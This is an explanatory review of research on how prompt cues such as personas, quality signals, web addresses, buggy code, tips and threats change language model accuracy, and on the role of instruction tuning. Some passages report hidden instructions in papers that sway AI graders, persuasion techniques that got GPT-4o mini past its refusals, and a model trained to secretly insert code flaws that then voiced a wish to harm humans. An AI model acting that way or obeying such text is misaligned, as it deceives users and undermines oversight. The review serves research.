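| Model | MMLU, no added persona | Matching persona | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
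| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

In most rows, the matching persona did about as badly as the average one, so the damage seems to come from including any persona in the prompt and to have little to do with expertise.

Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for social sciences or for MMLU's miscellaneous subjects, so they used a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" for both. With this persona, Llama's accuracy in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing among four options. On Qwen, these two areas account for the entire loss in the table. Qwen's accuracy with the science and humanities experts was exactly the same as with no persona, although Hu and colleagues report elsewhere that accuracy fell in all four areas. On Llama, the expert personas lowered accuracy by about 14 points in both science and the humanities.

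The scoring method matters too. A program placed the persona before five solved examples and the question, then checked which of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability. Because the models didn't write anything, this measures immediate recall, and a persona could not help by changing how a model works through a problem.

Hu and colleagues' most useful finding is that some models react to a persona much more than others. Developers usually put a persona in the *system prompt*, the text placed before a conversation to set the model's behavior. Mistral has no default system prompt, while Hu and colleagues regard Llama as the most heavily trained to follow one. The matching persona lowered MMLU scores by 1.4 points for Mistral, 2.7 for Qwen and 22.1 for Llama. Just emptying Llama's system prompt lowered its score by 4.4 points.

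The benefits followed the same order. With a persona called a "Safety Monitor", the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 1.9 points in Mistral, 7.0 in Qwen and 9.1 in Llama. If personas worked mainly as evidence about who wrote the text, a model's response should depend on what it learned from human documents. These results suggest that the response depends heavily on how later training taught the model to treat a system prompt. The evidence is weak, because the three models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

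### Tone, format and depth

A persona can make an answer more useful without making it more accurate. Qwen was asked to write an email requesting feedback on a quarterly report, and it wrote a polite two-sentence note. When told it was a professional writer, it added a subject line and requested feedback on the data analysis, the presentation and the clarity of the conclusions. Another model, acting as judge, gave the first email 7 out of 10 and the second 9.

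Hu and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. Telling Qwen it was an expert in the matching field raised its science and engineering score from 7.95 to 8.55 but lowered its coding score from 7.40 to 6.75. The researchers report that personas generally help with style, format and safety but hurt tasks that rely on knowledge from the original training.

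MT-Bench supports that split less strongly than the safety tests do. Each category has only ten questions, and many of the differences are no larger than the margins of error. Across all eight categories, expert personas left Qwen's average almost unchanged, at 7.53 against 7.56, and raised Llama's from 7.23 to 7.46. Mistral's scores fell in every category, including writing and roleplay, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16.

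One of the questions Mistral got wrong with a persona was about the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly counted only one of the 36 outcomes as totaling less than 3 and answered 35/36. When told it was a mathematician, it counted 3 + 6 = 9 such outcomes.

When Hu and colleagues had Mistral grade its own answers, it chose the ones written under the mathematician persona in 68 of 100 comparisons, even though the outside judge's mathematics score had dropped from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona. They attribute these choices to a preference for long, elaborate answers. A person who tries an expert persona on a few questions and likes the answers could make the same mistake.

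The safety gains are larger, but they are weak evidence about the influence of human training text. The full Safety Monitor description is about 150 tokens long and includes an instruction to maintain firm boundaries against harmful content, so a model that refuses more after reading it is following an instruction. The three safety tests also consist of requests that a model should refuse, so they don't show whether the persona makes it refuse harmless ones.

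Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, scored different qualities of an answer separately. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. One condition had no role, another had a generic line such as "You are an expert economist", and a third used the most suitable of 38 detailed roles, which a program picked for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition they came from.

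| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Selected detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Expertise depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The expert's answers seemed deeper but were harder to follow, and their accuracy stayed about the same. The gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out, so a study that reported only the average would have found that personas do almost nothing. The ratings in the accuracy row are a model's judgments, not checked against known answers, but they are consistent with the multiple-choice results.

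Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the question. On requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, answers with the selected role scored slightly higher overall than answers with no role (4.40 vs. 4.38). On requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, they scored lower (4.32 vs. 4.44). The selected roles also made answers substantially longer, with more caveats and technical terms, which may suit a worried patient better than someone trying to understand inflation.

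## Do signs of a good document lead to better answers?

A *quality cue* is a sign in the prompt that the document is good or reliable, such as a respected source, a high rating or clean code. A spelling mistake or a bug suggests the opposite. By the continuation heuristic, a model should write better text after good signs and worse text after bad ones.

Signs of a good document can lead to better answers only if quality, like truthfulness, clusters by author and source. A programmer who left one bug in a file has probably left others, so a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to more bugs after seeing one.

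Suppose half of all programmers are careful and make a mistake in 5% of their functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program), while the other half are careless and make a mistake in 40% of theirs. A model that has learned this can apply Bayes' rule to the functions already in a file.

| Functions so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
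| None | 50% | 22.5% |
| One clean | 39% | 19% |
| Three clean | 20% | 12% |
| One buggy | 89% | 36% |
| Three buggy | 99.8% | 40% |

One bug is stronger evidence of how careful a programmer is than three clean functions, because careless programmers also get most functions right. These numbers are invented, but they are a reason to expect bad signs to matter more than good ones when mistakes are fairly rare.

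### Labels in the training text

People usually have to guess what a quality cue meant in the training text. Some researchers avoided this by adding labels to the text before training.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140GB of text. They began each training sequence with a *control code* that named its source or subject, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. Users then pick a code to start the text the model generates. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider with the Horror code, and about a satisfied customer whose husband cuts up his own meat with the Reviews code.

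Some codes included a star rating. With "Rating: 5.0", the model praised a hair product, and with "Rating: 1.0" it complained about a flimsy case. The rating changed the reviewer's opinion of the product, not the quality of the writing. Adding "rated five stars" to a prompt may therefore produce a more enthusiastic answer instead of a better one, depending on what ratings usually measured in the training text. Keskar and colleagues print sample outputs like these but don't measure the size of the effect.

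They also used the codes in reverse, to work out which source a piece of text most resembles:

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source)

They gave every source the same prior probability and ranked the results. This directly measures the first factor in the mixture formula, the probability of each type of document given the prompt. The ranking could depend on details as small as a full stop. For "Global warming is a lie" without a full stop, the top source was a forum that explains things in simple terms. With a full stop, it was a forum for unpopular opinions, followed by one for conspiracy theories.

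In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence or line of code in the training text, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. They trained models with 124 million parameters on this text and then had them write after the "good" marker. Their output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers.

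That is a large difference, but it is between two models. Comparing the "good" and "bad" markers in the same model would isolate the effect of the cue. The markers worked much better in front of individual sentences or lines than in front of larger units of text, which suggests that quality varies a lot within a document.

The "good" marker reflected only what the scorer measured. For Python code, the scorer counted violations of PEP8, a style guide, so code could be marked "good" even if it didn't work. Training with the markers reduced style violations, but the model did worse than an ordinary one on HumanEval, a test of whether programs run correctly. Similarly, a prompt full of tidy code may make a model's code tidier without making it more correct.

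In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was about people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, biographies drawn from a pool of people so large that the model rarely saw the same person twice. The junk reduced the useful knowledge stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. When the researchers labeled every useful biography by putting a special token before it, the reduction was only twofold.

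Nobody told the model that the token marked useful text, so it must have learned this from the text itself. But the experiment measures how much the model learned, not whether adding the token to a prompt improves an answer.

### Web addresses as cues

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to what a user might do, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the source website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model of the same size, 1.6 billion parameters.

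The researchers then chose an address for each of ten tests, such as the invented www.factquizmaster.com for a test of common knowledge. They didn't try out alternatives first, so this is a reasonable test of a prediction made in advance. The addresses raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, and that of the ordinary model from 55.7% to 55.8%.

These gains are tiny, but the prompts also included five solved examples, which already showed what kind of document this was. Gao and colleagues got larger effects when they removed the examples and tested two real web addresses on the model trained with addresses. One belongs to a trivia site, and the other to 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The table gives accuracy in percent.

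| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia-site cue raised scores on all four tests, by up to 6.2 points, and the 4chan cue lowered them slightly on all four. Each test used 1,000 questions, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the trivia-site cue had a much larger effect than the 4chan cue, the reverse of the result of the persona experiments. The mixture formula predicts a larger effect from the good cue when a model's default answers are not already careful.

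However, a trivia site is both a source of correct facts and a place where people answer quiz questions, so the address may have worked by identifying the task, much as worked examples do. Wikipedia's address would be a useful comparison, because Wikipedia is fairly reliable but doesn't consist of quizzes.

Gao and colleagues did use Wikipedia's address in a different test, where the models wrote freely. Adding the address made both models' text less toxic, including the ordinary model's. An ordinary model can therefore associate an address with a tone, even if addresses hardly improve its answers. A comparison with a neutral address would show how much of the reduction came from Wikipedia's in particular.

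Training with labels also has a drawback, because a model that usually gets a label has less practice at inferring the source from the writing. A model trained with addresses throughout, without the final 10% of plain text, averaged only 50.3% when the prompt had no address. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, among models trained on artificial languages, those trained with labels were worse at inferring a document's hidden type from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer.

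### Buggy code in the prompt

Code rarely comes with a label for its quality, so a model has to infer quality from the code itself. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether bugs in a prompt lead to more bugs in the output of Codex, a language model further trained on Python code.

The researchers wrote a solution containing one subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then prompted Codex with a new problem preceded by three others with either correct or buggy solutions, and checked whether its program passed the tests. Some prompts also included a comment instructing Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

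Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the instruction didn't remove the difference. The gap between the two conditions grew with model size, although larger models still wrote more correct code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to the training text, where buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code. A larger model is better at predicting text, so it should also be better at predicting bugs.

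This is one of the stronger results for the continuation heuristic. If subtle bugs simply confused Codex, larger models should probably have been less affected by them. The result also matches the reversed-label experiments, where larger models were more likely to follow the examples in the prompt. Here, though, the buggy solutions were for different problems, so Codex could only match their general quality rather than follow a single reversed rule.

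A bug in the partial function a model is asked to complete can lower accuracy far more. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters. They solved 41.1% to 54.9% of the problems on the first attempt when the partial code was correct, but 0.5% to 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They did better with no partial code than with potentially buggy code, solving 3.9% to 9.3%.

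That drop is probably weak evidence for the heuristic, because the models seem to have overlooked the bug rather than adopted the habits of a careless programmer. They often wrote the same completion they would have written after correct code. Even if that completion was good, the bug above it would still make the whole program fail. In Chen and colleagues' test, by contrast, the buggy code belonged to earlier problems, so Codex could ignore it and still write a correct program.

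### The professor and the conspiracy theorist

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested good and bad signs on the original GPT-3, a base model. It used 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a myth or misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counted as true if it stated nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true but not informative.

The default prompt was a short list of trivia questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt used nearly the same list, but first explained that the answers came from a Professor Smith, who was told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prompt contained three answers from a conspiracy theorist. Lin and colleagues also tried a chat between two strangers, a blog post by "Alex9137", and no added text. The table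 gives the percentage of GPT-3's answers that people judged to be in each category.

| Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default trivia list | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Professor Smith | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Chat | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| No added text | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |

The professor prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's share of true answers, but mostly because the model declined to answer more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about 3 points over the default. That share was slightly lower than with the chat, the blog post or no added text, though differences that small could be due to chance.

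Even the 3-point gain over the default is doubtful. When Lin and colleagues wrote the first 437 questions, they discarded any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with the default prompt. This lowered the default prompt's score and gave other prompts an advantage.

This result is hard to explain with the mixture formula. GPT-3's default answers were poor, so a good cue could have improved them a lot. People could find the relevant knowledge, since a person with internet access gave answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

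One possible defense is that the question was a stronger cue than the professor. People mostly write about smashed mirrors when they discuss superstition, so the usual continuation is seven years of bad luck. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the function of a monkey's paw, it described a talisman that grants wishes, as in a well-known horror story. When they changed "paw" to "tail", it correctly answered that the tail helps with balance. They turned other questions about myths into ordinary ones by changing one to three words, and larger models did better on these versions.

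This defense makes sense, but nobody could have used it to calculate beforehand how little the professor would help.

The conspiracy theorist prompt had a clearer effect, cutting the share of answers that were both true and useful from 18.2% to 10.9%. This fits the idea that bad signs are stronger evidence than good ones. But the prompt was made up of example false answers, so GPT-3 may have simply identified the task as answering like a conspiracy theorist. A prompt with correct answers from someone who sounds unreliable would separate the two explanations.

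### Publications, ratings and spelling

Naming a respected publication in a prompt is an obvious way to signal quality. Gao and colleagues cite Weller and colleagues (2024), who found that phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" improve a model's performance. The phrase could help by signalling that the text is reliable, but in an instruction-tuned model it could also act as an instruction to repeat what Wikipedia says. Naming a made-up encyclopaedia would be a good control, because it would give the same instruction without pointing to real articles.

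Claims about a document's quality can also affect a model that is reading it. *This is an Excellent Paper*, a study described in Wharton's *Research and Insights*, tested whether instructions hidden in papers could influence the grades models gave them. Over roughly 40,000 trials, the instructions had negligible effects on most frontier models, although Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to some long ones. Older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, raised their scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The study shows that a trick that works on one model may have almost no effect on a newer one, but it didn't directly test quality cues, because the hidden text gave instructions and the outcome was a grade.

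The predicted effect of spelling mistakes depends on who made them. If the model is continuing one author's essay, early mistakes should make later ones more likely. But a question and its answer usually have different authors. On a forum, an expert may reply carefully to a badly spelled question, or someone may answer a well-written one with a joke. A good test would put the same mistakes either in the question or in the first sentence of the answer. If the heuristic is right, mistakes in the answer should do more harm.

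The same distinction applies to any cue in a user's message to a chatbot. A clean, well-organized request shows that the user writes well, which is only indirect evidence about the assistant.

### Tips, threats and deep breaths

Some popular additions to prompts aren't obviously signs of a good document. Users offer the model a tip, threaten it, tell it that their career depends on the answer, or say please. In 2023, a popular prompt for math problems began "Take a deep breath". Late that year, some users claimed that GPT-4 wrote less when the prompt gave the month as December, supposedly because people do less work before the holidays.

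Each of these can have an explanation from human text. The trouble is that the opposite result can have one too.

| Cue | Explanation if it works as claimed | Explanation for the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | Paid professionals take more care | Posts that offer money attract spam |
| A threat | People are careful when mistakes are dangerous | Threats appear in quarrels, where few people explain anything well |
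| An emotional appeal | People put more effort into serious requests | Desperate people get sympathy instead of solutions |
| Politeness | Polite questions get considered replies | Experts are often blunt with each other |
| "Take a deep breath" | Patient tutors say it before a hard problem | It appears in advice about anxiety, which contains little math |
| A December date | People slow down before the holidays | People rush to meet end-of-year deadlines |

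All of these explanations are at least somewhat plausible, and several are probably true of some documents. But we can't predict anything from the table until someone measures which kind of document is more common and how good its answers are.

Wharton also summarizes *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), a controlled test in which neither offering models a tip nor threatening them significantly improved their results on difficult benchmarks. The prompt sometimes changed scores on individual questions dramatically, but there was no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question.

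Those changes help explain why such tricks gain a following. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, with or without a tip. If a researcher asks each question ten times with the tip and ten times without, the two scores will differ by at least 40 percentage points on about 23 of the questions by chance alone. On around half of those, the score will be higher with the tip. A user who tries the tip on one of these higher-scoring questions will probably conclude that it works, and can then find a reason in the table.

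The "deep breath" prompt is also hard to evaluate because its best-known version continues "and work on this problem step-by-step", which alone improves math scores in many older models. Any test of "take a deep breath" has to compare the full sentence with the same sentence without those words.

Social cues can change a model's behavior without making it more accurate. In another Wharton study, classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and commitment, raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% on requests it was designed to refuse. The model may have learned this from human text, since people often give in to the same techniques. But answering a hard science question may require extra knowledge, which agreeing to a request does not.

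To make a real prediction from the December claim, researchers could compare the length of training-text replies written in December with those from other months, on the same kinds of sites, and publish the expected difference before testing a model. For threats and offers of a tip, they could use a model with control codes to rank the sources that each phrase most resembles, as Keskar and colleagues did with statements about global warming. If offers of a tip resembled spam more than professional advice, the heuristic would predict worse answers, and an improvement would count against it.

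## Why did instruction tuning leave these tricks less to do?

Tests on instruction-tuned models have mostly found smaller gains from these tricks than the early work reported. One explanation is the *default-context hypothesis*. A model's default context is the kind of author and document its output resembles when the prompt doesn't specify either. For a base model, this is a mixture of everyone who might have written the question and its answer. If instruction tuning makes a careful, knowledgeable assistant the default, adding a cue for careful writing changes little.

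### A higher starting point

In the earlier numerical example, where 20% of documents were careful, a cue six times as likely to appear in them raised accuracy from 50% to 70%. Suppose that tuning raises the careful share to 95%. If careful answers are still right 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, accuracy with no cue is now

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.875

After instruction tuning, the odds of careful to careless are 19 to 1, and the same cue raises them to 114 to 1. This increases the careful share from 95% to 99.1% and accuracy to about 89.6%, so the cue now adds 2 points instead of 20.

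A cue of this kind could add at most 2.5 points, because accuracy can't pass 90%, but a cue for a careless author could in principle take away 47.5 points. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for several starting points.

| Careful share before the cue | Accuracy with no cue | Cue 6 times as likely in careful documents | Cue 6 times as likely in careless documents | Cue 36 times as likely in careless documents |
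|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.0% | +20.0 | −8.0 | −9.7 |
| 50% | 65.0% | +17.9 | −17.9 | −23.6 |
| 80% | 80.0% | +8.0 | −20.0 | −35.0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | +2.1 | −9.5 | −30.2 |
| 99% | 89.5% | +0.4 | −2.4 | −12.8 |

A strong sign of carelessness still causes a 30-point drop at 95%, but only a 13-point drop at 99%, so a firm enough default would protect a model from bad cues too. The table's figures hold only if tuning doesn't change how strongly the model reacts to a cue, which is doubtful.

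### Training a prompt into a model

The hypothesis requires that training can have the same effect as a prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt was the set of fourteen helpful conversations mentioned earlier, which ran to about 4,600 words. Two of the researchers had written the conversations ad hoc, before they built any of the tests.

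A prompt that long takes up space and computation on every request, so they wanted its effect without its text. Training the model on the prompt doesn't have the same effect as including it. If a model reads the numbers from 1 to 63, it predicts 64 next. If a developer trains it on that list, it learns that text tends to look like the list, but it doesn't learn to start a new text with 64.

Askell and colleagues' solution was *context distillation*. They trained a model to assign the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model assigned with it. The training minimizes

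L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model, and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the original model, with the prompt, gives one next word 80% and another 20%, while the model in training gives each 50%. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. When the model in training reaches 75% and 25%, the loss falls to about 0.007.

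In terms of the mixture formula, the training takes the mixture that the model reached after a cue and makes it the starting mixture.

The researchers used text that was half general training text and half questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with the label "Assistant:" before each answer. They put the long prompt in front of this text and recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Then they trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt.

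The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on about 200 pairs of better and worse replies that the researchers had written. The largest distilled and prompted models also produced less toxic text than the plain base models, by similar amounts. However, the toxicity test put each opening in a dialogue where the user asked for a non-toxic ending. The plain models didn't get that request, which may explain some of the improvement.

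People who chatted with both the prompted model and the distilled one preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that distillation lost a little of the prompt's effect.

They also compared distillation with ordinary training on the prompt's text. Distillation did better, but most of its advantage disappeared when they put two short conversations at the start of both models' context. The model with the weaker default must therefore have gained more from those conversations, as the hypothesis predicts.

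This experiment shows that training can make a model behave without a prompt as it would with one, but not that commercial instruction tuning works mainly this way, since commercial tuning also teaches models to follow requests and may teach them new facts.

### The Assistant in the base model

If tuning selects an author that the base model could already imitate, the base model should contain some trace of that author. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in models' internal activations that seems to encode being an AI assistant. The Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that extreme, the models seemed to lose their identity as assistants. The same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent those helpful, professional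 humans.

Like cues, training examples also seem to act as evidence about the author. When researchers trained a model to secretly add security flaws to code that users requested, it began to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Someone who secretly adds flaws to code is probably not a careful, well-meaning assistant. In another version of the experiment, the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so the flaws were no longer evidence of bad character. That model trained on essentially the same code but didn't change in this broader way.

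These results are about character and don't measure how much tuning improves accuracy. Marks and colleagues note that a model can portray a knowledgeable assistant and still produce the false claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare this to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. They also warn that structures carried over from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding a disproportionate number of the carried-over structures.

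### Written-out steps in the tuning data

Tuning can also fix a way of answering. If the tuning data shows the working for math problems, the model may write steps without the step-by-step phrase. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, found that ChatGPT did this on arithmetic. (Their first author is Jiuhai Chen, not the Chen of the buggy-code test.)

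They used nearly the same problem sets as Kojima and colleagues but added a condition in which ChatGPT got only the question. In the other two conditions, they added either Kojima and colleagues' answer line or the step-by-step phrase to the question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Question alone | With answer line | With step-by-step phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
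| MultiArith | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| AQUA-RAT | 53.5 | 31.1 | 53.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |
| Last letters | about 3 | 1.0 | 70.4 |

In one problem, a tower of 32 blocks has 4 blue blocks, twice as many yellow ones and an unknown number of red ones. Given only the question, ChatGPT set up an equation and got 20 red blocks. GPT-3 just answered "16 red blocks."

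On other tasks, the phrase still helped a great deal. In a problem about three players swapping balls, ChatGPT immediately gave the wrong color for Bob's ball. With the phrase added, it followed each swap and got the right answer.

Chen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had been trained on arithmetic problems with written-out steps. They had no access to its training data, but they note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes adding problems from GSM8K's training set. By 2024, according to *To CoT or not to CoT?*, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default on reasoning problems.

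The split between tasks counts against the broadest version of the default-context hypothesis, because a generally careful assistant should track swapped balls as carefully as it adds up blocks. A habit that ChatGPT learned specifically for arithmetic explains the results better.

### Tuning can also strengthen a cue

The step-by-step phrase produced a larger gain in OpenAI's early instruction-tuned models than in the original GPT-3. If tuning only changed models' default behavior, the gain should have shrunk as soon as developers started tuning them.

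Perhaps tuning first made models respond more strongly to requests and only later made written steps the default. The mixture arithmetic can illustrate this if the two types are replies that show their working, which are right 90% of the time, and replies that don't, which are right 40% of the time. Suppose 20% of replies show their working by default:

- If the phrase doubles the odds of a reply with working, accuracy rises by 6.7 points.
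- If tuning makes the model respond more strongly, so that the phrase multiplies those odds by 20, accuracy rises by 31.7 points.
- If 95% of replies already show their working, the stronger phrase adds only 2.4 points.

So the gain can grow and then shrink. The hypothesis can fit this pattern, but only if we add a second effect of tuning that it didn't predict. That second effect would also explain why, in Hu and colleagues' tests, personas did the most damage to the model the researchers considered most heavily tuned to follow system prompts.

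*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) provides some evidence of this stronger response inside a model. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU questions where the prompt asserted a wrong answer, and measured the influence of individual attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens. In earlier layers, the ten strongest heads in the tuned version had an average influence of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base version. In later layers, the ten strongest heads had almost the same influence in both versions.

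That comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because picking the strongest heads in the tuned version favors heads that tuning happened to strengthen. A line fitted to all the early heads had a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. Even so, tuning seems to have made this model more responsive to a claim in the prompt.

Instruction tuning doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) measured sensitivity to changes that keep a prompt's meaning, such as spelling errors, rewordings and different formats. Models tuned in the conventional way were often more sensitive than their base versions. Llama-3-8B was more sensitive after tuning on every dataset in the study.

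Askell and colleagues found something similar on LAMBADA, which tests language prediction on passages from stories. Spacing and punctuation changed accuracy much more than the long assistant prompt did, and adding the prompt didn't narrow the gap in accuracy between formats. Having a default author may reduce how much a model gains from cues about authors without making it robust to everything else in a prompt.

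### Harder baselines and easier tests

Some of the decline may come from how researchers measured the effect. In Kojima and colleagues' test on GSM8K, the phrase raised text-davinci-002's accuracy by 30.3 points compared with prompting for an immediate answer. In nearly the same comparison using Chen and colleagues' figures, ChatGPT gained 30.4 points. ChatGPT's gain disappears only when the baseline is the question alone.

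ChatGPT scored about 34 points higher than text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, both with the answer line and with the phrase. The gap between answering at once and writing steps was therefore about the same for both models. This suggests that, on this test, the phrase stopped helping because ChatGPT wrote steps by default, not because it was more capable.

The result was different on MultiArith. ChatGPT scored 79.0% with the answer line, so the phrase could add at most 21 points. It added 17, compared with 61 for text-davinci-002. Most of that decline is because ChatGPT was more capable and already scored near the test's ceiling. ChatGPT's habit of writing out steps by default explains much of the rest, since adding the phrase to the question alone raised its score by only about 4 points.

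The comparison is imperfect because the two models differ in many ways. An answer line is also a weaker constraint in a chat, where the model can still write steps after it.

Prompting tricks can have small effects even when scores are far from perfect. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested personas, step-by-step reasoning and explanations on the task of finding psychological themes in text, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3. None of these additions made a statistically significant difference over the baseline prompt. On one theme, Llama 3.3's baseline F1 score was only 0.51. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.) Step-by-step reasoning raised that score to 0.60, the largest gain from this technique, so the lack of statistical significance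 doesn't prove that there was no effect.

### Were the early effects real?

For some tricks, the original gain may have come mostly from selecting the best result. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) re-examined EmotionPrompt, a method that adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts. The 2023 EmotionPrompt paper claimed a relative improvement of 115%, but it emphasized the best of 11 sentences. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over all the sentences, the improvement was 4.42% on the same family of tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks.

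Picking the best of several prompts can produce an apparent gain even if none of them helps. If 11 sentences have no effect and chance shifts each score by about 3 points, the best of them will, on average, look almost 5 points better than no sentence. This could explain many small published gains, but not a 61-point gain on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues tested each zero-shot prompt in a single run, but they always took the most likely token, so repeated runs would have given the same result.

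In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues also tested several tricks on six instruction-tuned models, using 750 questions they had checked by hand. Their baseline let models write at any length before the final answer. On average, the step-by-step phrase changed accuracy by 0%, while expert personas and emotional appeals each added about 1%, but neither gain was statistically significant. The phrase lengthened GPT-4o's replies from an average of 531 characters to 931 but barely changed its accuracy.

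Models writing steps by default can't be the whole reason the phrase didn't help, because GPT-3.5 often wrote steps only when the prompt asked for them and still didn't benefit from the phrase. But three of the five question sets covered common sense or science, where the phrase had rarely helped much even in older models.

Vaugrante and colleagues also told the models that the user was either very educated or very uneducated. Neither description significantly changed accuracy. This doesn't contradict the claim that careless personas can do harm, because these prompts described the user rather than whoever writes the answer.

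The study could easily have detected a 20-point gain but might have missed a 2-point one. With 4,500 answers per condition and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error for a difference is nearly 2 points. So its results are consistent with the model already answering carefully by default, but also with the tricks never having worked.

Expert personas are the hardest case to judge because it is unclear whether they helped base models in the first place. The evidence that they did is a gain of three BLEU points in one small model, with no proper control.

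### One model before and after tuning

The best test would extend the comparison between a base model and its tuned version that was suggested for personas. Both versions would answer the same questions under each of four conditions, with the prompt containing a cue for a careful author, a cue for a careless author, an unrelated sentence of the same length, or no addition.

If the default-context hypothesis is right, the careful cue should help the base model much more than the tuned one. If the early gains were luck, it should help neither. If the tuned model's gain is small only because the test is too easy, the gain should be larger on harder questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

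*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) has the closest existing design. It tests the same model before and after fine-tuning on a task, using a fixed set of rewordings. But the rewordings all express the same instruction, so they don't test cues that suggest a better or worse author.

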